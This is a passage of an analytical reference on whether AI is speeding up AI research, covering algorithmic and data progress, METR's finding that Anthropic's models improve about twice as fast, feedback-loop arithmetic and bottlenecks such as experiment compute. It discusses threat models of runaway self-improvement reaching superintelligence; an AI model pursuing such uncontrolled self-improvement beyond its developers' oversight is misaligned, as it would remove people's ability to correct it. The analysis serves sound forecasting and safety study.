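The exponent b was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gains more from each increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the error above the minimum down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The two exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4.

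Most later refinements to the Transformer, by contrast, seem to improve it by about the same factor at any size, because a version without them had nearly the same exponent, 0.089.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that helps more at large scale, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Advice published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that both should grow by roughly 3.2 times. The two approaches give similar results in small training runs, but the results diverge in large ones.

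Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. That total comes from multiplying a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the better division of compute and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the progress, measured in doublings. Someone who trained only very small models over the whole period might have gained only 20-fold from better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

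The size of the effect at large scale is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the result for 2023 applies to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 36,000-fold. Developers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers, but few people have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence is conclusive that progress has favoured large runs, which seems too strong for an extrapolation this long.

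Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer invents nothing and trains the same kind of model with more compute every year, its algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the newer design's advantage grows with scale. The same algorithms show no improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer.

### When better algorithms need more compute

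The usual model treats algorithms and compute as interchangeable, with capability (C) equal to algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (T). Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. The table applies both formulas to the same invented numbers.

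| Situation | A | T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute grows tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both grow tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formulas give different results only in the second row, where algorithms improve while compute stays fixed. Leading developers have never been in that position for long. Their compute has grown while their algorithms improved, as in the move from the first row to the last, and this history fits both formulas equally well. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much AI researchers could achieve by improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

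The alternative formula is deliberately extreme. In reality, compute probably limits some improvements and not others, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

### What researchers had reason to look for

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why progress has favoured large runs, which economists call directed technical change. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with it and had little reason to search for ways to get more out of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers could start searching for those, and so could AI systems working on the same chips.

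The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support, with a 31-fold speed-up on a small model and fixed hardware. Part of the speed-up came from using the chips more fully, which estimates of training operations don't include, and the first program was far from the best possible. Still, the result suggests that small-scale progress can be much faster when people compete to achieve it.

A limit on compute could also make good methods harder to find. A method that works best at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Ho's essay gives the example of training a model to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. But if compute stopped growing, developers would still have their existing chips and could keep running tests at today's largest scale, though only a few at a time.

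### Better data

These methods also count better training data as "algorithmic" progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has contributed most of this progress in recent years. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having an almost identical architecture. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to the tasks people use to test models.

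Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) have since run a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and newer designs raised it 3.7-fold.

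Changing both together brought 1.57-fold growth a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the improvements partly overlap here too.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed a gain of at most about threefold to data, based on other people's work. Their own experiments could not detect gains from data, because every model was trained and tested on text from the same collection. Patel and Han's results are better evidence about data, but only for small models. Careful filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has little room for useless text, while a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality and may gain less.

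Filtering the web is also a limited source of progress, since there is only so much text to choose from. Patel and Han did not test artificial data, which developers can keep producing. AI could run the many small experiments needed to choose better data, which are easy to automate. It could also write new problems, or build practice environments in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect creating problems and environments to have more room for growth than filtering.

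AI-made data is most promising where a computer can check the answer. If a model attempts a mathematics problem 100 times and a program identifies the three correct solutions, the next model can learn from those three without a better model to teach it. Without such a check, the data may repeat the older model's mistakes. Millidge also doubts that this approach could lead to a sudden leap. He thinks the need to cover one skill after another, with experts writing many of the examples, suggests that models still lack a general ability to learn.

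### If training compute stood still

Software could keep AI improving if the number of people and experiments keeps increasing, but probably more slowly than now. The table shows how effective compute grows through efficiency alone, before any feedback. The earlier inputs, which assumed that training compute was still growing, gave 3.8 doublings, or 17 ECI points, a year.

| Growth in efficiency after training compute stops growing | Doublings of effective compute a year | ECI points a year |
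|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold, the rate in small-scale tests | 0.7 | 3 |
| 3-fold, the 2024 estimate for pretraining | 1.6 | 7 |
| 10-fold, Ho's best guess for all training | 3.3 | 15 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that none of the tenfold growth depended on larger training runs or one-off advances. The first row may be too pessimistic because it leaves out artificial data and everything after pretraining. A rate between those in the first two rows seems most likely, or a sixth to two-fifths of the earlier pace. Progress would be slower still if compute for experiments also stopped growing.

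The slowdown might take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects a lag of perhaps two to three years between slower growth in compute and slower progress in AI. Ho also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. If so, software has already sustained progress for a short period, though outsiders know little about recent training runs.

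AI feedback could make up some of the difference, but its strength depends on the same uncertain estimates. The earlier value of about 1 for the return to research (r) was based on threefold growth in efficiency. Tenfold growth would raise r to 2.1, and 1.57-fold growth would lower it to 0.4. The loop gain changes in the same proportion. Many of the higher estimates therefore make runaway growth look more likely, but only to the extent that the gains came from research rather than extra training compute. Ho expects compute shortages to prevent a software explosion, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15 per cent if AI research becomes automated.

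## Has AI already sped up AI research?

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has a measurable effect, though it covers one company and about one year.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

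The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that the current pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

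### How firm is the twofold figure?

The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggests two possible explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

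The estimate also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could show a one-off gain at Claude Mythos, with progress continuing at the same pace as before. But METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule this out. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

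METR lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on the messier work that makes up much of research. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any speed-up measured against it look too large. On the other hand, the speed-up could grow as Anthropic automates more of its research.

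Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even the redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it was not unanimous.

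### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In its explanation, it is confident only that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Such causes probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

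The slope of the index has changed before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted trends to data from 2023 onwards and found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. People invented those methods, so a steeper slope alone is not evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A similar discovery inside Anthropic could have caused part of the 2026 speed-up, and the public cannot tell how thoroughly METR could rule this out.

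In the spring, just after Mythos had produced a large gain, Todd thought a jump in model size was a more likely explanation than a large rise in researchers' productivity. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A much larger model brings forward capabilities that would otherwise have come later, but a developer can't keep increasing model size at the same rate. METR's finding about compute counts against this explanation, and so do the later internal models, which stayed on the steeper line.

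So far, AI has contributed mostly by helping people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic has a reason to measure the speed-up, because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

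Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the threshold.

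In September, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI, and when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, uses the filings for Anthropic's share sale to trace how this position changed within weeks. Anthropic said in its first amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in its second, on 10 November, that it had done so. It based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

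These statements are less contradictory than they look. Estimates of 1.7, 1.9 and just under 2 all lie well inside METR's interval, and a threshold of exactly 2 turns small differences into opposite answers. The baselines also differ. METR compares the past year with the average pace over the previous 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace, so a 1.9-fold speed-up on METR's measure could be smaller on Anthropic's. Whether the speed-up is still rising matters much more for the feedback loop than whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.1.

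### What researchers feel and what trials measure

Researchers report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity differs from company productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and similarly found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

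*AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) describes one part of that research, a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Experienced programmers completed 245 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for almost five years on average. They expected AI tools to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The trial cannot be used to estimate the effect of 2026 models, and even at the time METR expected AI to help more on smaller projects and with less experienced programmers. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up.

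Developers also publish figures for the work that AI completes. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, with wide differences between tasks. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that checking the AI's attempt takes half an hour, and that the person does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails. At a 23 per cent success rate, the average time is 2.8 hours, a saving of 6 per cent. At 46 per cent, it is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 per cent. In this invented case, doubling the success rate increases the saving almost fivefold, so a small improvement in reliability can matter a lot once the AI saves more time than checking takes. Researchers still have to do the kinds of work at which the agents fail, which limits the gain.

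Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26 per cent of research work has a similar limit. If that work took no human time, people would have about 1.35 times as much time for everything else. The total effect could be larger because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, but the 26 per cent figure does not measure that help.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day as engineers did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

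Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, asked how much research the extra code could represent. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as useful and concise as code written before 2025, then applies several standard economic models. All of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude has checked the mathematics, but a second person has not.

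The answer depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If a researcher spends half the day coding and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. A reader makes this objection on LessWrong, where Kwa also posted the note. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of the new code is wasted.

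More flexible research allows a larger gain. A researcher can use cheap code to run extra analyses, build better tools or try an idea instead of thinking it through. A common formula for this is:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

Here s is coding's share of research. The table is this reference's own illustration and holds the amount of other work constant.

| Coding's share of research | Output if useful code rises 8-fold | Output if only half the code is useful |
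|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| One third | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| One half | 2.8-fold | 2.0-fold |

A gain of 1.5-fold to threefold per researcher seems a reasonable estimate from the code figures, far below the 12-fold gain reported in the polls. The company's research effort probably rose by less, because its researchers share limited computing power for experiments.

### From research effort to loop gain

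Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop gain by asking how much more research effort a developer gets from each extra ECI point. The figures given earlier imply that the loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so one point is worth roughly 15 per cent more effective compute (ln 10 / 15 ≈ 0.15). With a return to research of 1, a 15 per cent rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 15 per cent, which adds one more point.

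They estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent, which gives a loop gain of 9 / 15, or 0.6. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, gains of 9 per cent per point compound to a fourfold increase in research effort, while gains of 15 per cent would compound to more than ninefold. The code figures suggest a smaller increase than either.

But the threshold depends on the return to research (r), which is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent. At r = 1.7, the threshold falls to 9 per cent and the loop would be just about self-sustaining. An r of 2.1, which fits Ho's tenfold growth in efficiency, gives a loop gain of nearly 1.3, while an r of 0.4, from the small-scale tests of data and architecture, gives only 0.24. I think this calibration is good enough to show that the loop isn't negligible, but not which side of the threshold it is on.

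METR's finding gives a second estimate, which avoids having to measure research effort. If feedback multiplies growth by 1 / (1 − G), a steady speed-up of S implies:

G = 1 − 1/S

For a 1.9-fold speed-up, G is about 0.47, and a range of 1.5 to 2.5 gives 0.33 to 0.6. This is the reference's own arithmetic, not METR's, and it assumes the following:

- AI caused the whole speed-up. If it caused 80 per cent, the speed-up due to AI is 1.72 and G is 0.42.
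- There was no feedback before October 2025. If AI was already making progress 10 per cent faster by then, the total multiplier is 2.1 and G is 0.52.
- Outside inputs kept growing at their old rates.
- Growth has settled at its new pace.

The last assumption matters most, and it may well be false. In the simulation described earlier, growth takes about two years to approach its new pace, so a feedback loop in its first year has to be much stronger than an established one to produce the same average speed-up. The last column of the table uses that simulation, with feedback starting from zero in October 2025.

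| Average speed-up over the year | Loop gain if growth has settled | Loop gain if feedback began in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, with other developers' models | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 1.5, bottom of METR's interval | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1.9, METR's estimate | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2.8, top of METR's interval | 0.64 | 1.02 |

AI helped researchers before October 2025, but coding agents became much better around then and their help has kept growing, so neither column describes what happened. The true value could also be lower than in both columns if a large share of the speed-up came from people's discoveries. The measurement therefore fits both a weak loop that has already had most of its effect and a loop close to the threshold.

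The index may not measure effective compute so neatly, because that would imply a very large jump in efficiency. With the inputs used earlier, effective compute grows by 3.8 doublings a year, of which efficiency supplies 1.6 and training compute 2.2. If training compute kept its old pace while the total grew 1.9 times as fast, efficiency must have grown by about 5 doublings, or more than 30-fold in a year instead of threefold. To sustain that in the settled case, with r at 1, AI's help would have to multiply research effort about tenfold every year. A growing r or a fast start could reduce that figure, but none of the estimates based on code comes near it. Anthropic may have found unusually large improvements in post-training, or the index may have risen faster than the general ability of its models.

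### Naam's objection

Naam argued in September that AI had reached a higher level of capability, but that its rate of improvement had not kept rising the way it would in a runaway loop.

METR's data are enough to answer half of this objection. Given the unreleased models, it is hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, at least for Anthropic, so the rate itself has probably risen. The data are also evidence against Naam's guess about the strength of the loop, which implied a speed-up of at most 1.25 times. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, though one of its ways of analysing the benchmarks gave a figure as low as 1.1. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt may have guessed too low as well. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

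The data do not show that the rate is still rising, which is the more important question. METR's headline figure compares a single slope before October 2025 with a single slope after it, so it cannot detect a change in slope within the second period. There is a faint sign of such a change, because adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which means they must lie somewhat above the line fitted to the earlier ones. But the increase is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a handful of models can easily fall above a line by chance.

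Cotra reads the same report very differently from Naam. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her argument depends mostly on that condition. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

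### What a second year of data would distinguish

Three explanations of the first year's pace imply very different paces in the second. The table shows the earlier simulation's results for each explanation, with the size of the effect chosen so that the first year matches METR's 1.9. The figures are again this reference's own, and give the average pace as a multiple of the pace before October 2025.

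| Explanation | Year to October 2026 | Year to October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off rise in researchers' productivity | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Feedback that has settled, with a loop gain of 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| New feedback, with a loop gain of 0.85 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

A one-off rise would have to be about 15-fold to produce the first year's result by itself. That is more than even Anthropic's employees claim, so a one-off rise can hardly be the whole explanation. Part of the speed-up could still come from such a rise and fade. If the pace fell back towards 1.1, Naam would have been right about the outcome. If it stayed near 1.9, fast and steady growth would look much more plausible than it does now.

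Even a rise towards 4.9 wouldn't prove that growth was running away. With a loop gain of 0.85, the pace would eventually settle at nearly seven times its old value. With a loop gain of 1.02, which fits the top of METR's interval, simulated growth would reach infinity after about 22 months. The two paths would look much alike for most of the second year. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how fast Anthropic's staff and computing power grew and how much more of the research AI had taken over.

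Anthropic's own decisions will complicate the comparison. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. A complete six-week standstill would reduce a true pace of 1.9 to about 1.7 over the year, but the actual effect should be smaller because other research continues. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. This wait slightly lengthens each round of the loop. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, so outsiders will depend even more on access to unreleased ones.

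Perplexity data would help explain the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time, and has asked other developers to do the same. Developers have less room to tune perplexity to particular benchmarks if they keep the test text out of the training data, but it doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. If Anthropic's perplexity had started improving faster when its benchmark scores did, the speed-up would probably reflect better models in general. If only the benchmark scores had sped up, post-training or the choice of benchmarks would be the more likely explanation, and the gains might not help much with research.

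## What could hold the feedback below the threshold?

The first year of measurements at Anthropic is consistent with a loop gain anywhere from about 0.3 to slightly above 1, so even a modest restraint could determine whether growth runs away. Shortages of power and capital would limit the supply of chips, which would reduce the value of algorithms that work best at large scale. Research itself also faces restraints: developers need computing power to test ideas, AI still does some research tasks badly, it may improve mainly at work that a computer can check, and people may decide to slow down.

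### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a developer gets a thousand times as much research labour from AI but no more chips for experiments. If labour and compute are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the lack of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If they are complements, every idea still needs its own experiment, and most of the extra researchers have to wait for chips.

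Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when two inputs work only in fixed proportions, and it rises as one becomes better able to replace the other. Inputs are complements below 1 and substitutes above 1. If compute (K) and labour (L) matter equally at the start, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

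| Increase in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | None | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | None | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| 1,000-fold | None | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 330-fold |

When σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort. The loop gain starts to fall long before effort reaches that ceiling, because each further rise in labour has less effect. A loop gain of 1.2 would drop to 1 after labour grew by only 40 per cent.

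Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI developers. They first showed that if σ is above 1 and AI can do all the research, software alone can cause an explosion when φ + λ exceeds 1, which is the same as a return to research above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. With φ above 1, research by a fixed human staff would accelerate even without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

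The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on compute. A company that needs the two in nearly fixed proportions should spend a smaller share, because the same amount of compute now costs less.

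The companies shifted their spending towards compute, and the estimate of σ in the first version of the analysis is 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much of it per employee, so compute and labour would be strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as their company's largest, so experiments get more expensive as those models grow. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as we would expect if experiments were indispensable. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

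The two versions disagree by more than random error can explain. A range of two standard errors runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 in the first version and stays below 0.8 in the second. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, which the analysis assumes rather than tests.

The data on research compute are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The size of the ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

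A constant ratio also makes the second result hard to take literally, because it means the number of frontier-sized experiments did not grow for a decade. If extra researchers had achieved nothing without more experiments, algorithmic progress should have faded, unless φ was about 1. Instead, algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Either companies ran more experiments than the data suggest, or researchers learned to get more from small ones, or researchers and experiments are not such strict complements.

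Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

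If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a developer can repeat last year's experiments with half as much compute. On this argument, better software relieves the shortage of experimental compute without any new chips.

But the developer will also use the method in its next large model. That model will be more capable for the same training compute, and an experiment at the new frontier will take as much compute as one did at the old frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that the improvement cancels out, because the number of frontier-sized experiments the developer can run depends only on the ratio of research compute to training compute.

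The counter-argument is weaker if small experiments can stand in for full-sized ones. When results from runs a thousandth of full size carry over, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand experiments. A fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion, but AI could keep increasing the advantage by getting better at predicting which small results will carry over. Agents have room to improve, since people chose their experiments in the NanoGPT speedrun far more carefully than agents did.

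AI systems that do research need chips, so they compete for compute with the experiments they are supposed to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so this use of compute was easy to ignore before. It will be harder to ignore if AI labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

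### The tasks that AI cannot speed up

Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as to training runs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days. This is about nine times faster than before, and the tasks that AI did not speed up take over 90 per cent of that time.

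| Share of work that AI cannot speed up | Overall gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Gain if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 per cent | 9-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 per cent | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 1 per cent | 50-fold | 100-fold |

A single ninefold rise in research has a limited effect. If the return to research is 1, the rise eventually makes algorithms nine times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. That is 3.2 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace without feedback. Growth then returns to its old rate, because making the fast tasks even faster saves almost no time.

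The obvious reply is that AI keeps becoming able to do more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this, treating research tasks as complements. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology increases the research AI supplies per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only the replacement of human labour.

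If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the speed of research depends only on how much work is left for people, and halving that share doubles the speed. The loop gain is then r × μ. If r is 1 and μ is 0.5, AI efficiency has to double twice to halve the human share, and the loop gain is 0.5. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if the human share shrinks faster, in percentage terms, than efficiency grows. Human-only tasks can therefore restrain growth for a long time even while their number keeps falling.

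Some forecasters expect AI to automate the remaining tasks soon. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, though developers have started with the easiest.

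### Good engineers, poor judges

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions, which have no automatic score, were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

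An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for chips. It could search the web but could not find the answers there. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault in the harness. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

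The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. One grader called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

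The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, whereas a person might have started again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the new agent found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

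Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway improvement is imminent. These biases could have lowered the scores but probably don't explain such clear failures. The choice of model may matter more, because the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and developers have since trained better ones.

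Before the experiment, 12 of the collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic.

The gap between engineering and judgement may also close. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise weak research, developers could use their verdicts to train models to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not check whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just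 as accurate.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still supplied most of the judgement, so AI with weak judgement can still speed up the work a lot. Further gains are limited, though, because people's time eventually becomes the main constraint.

### Narrow progress

AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Developers can train a model on thousands of attempts at making a program faster, because a computer can score each attempt. They have no such score for managing a company or choosing a worthwhile research question.

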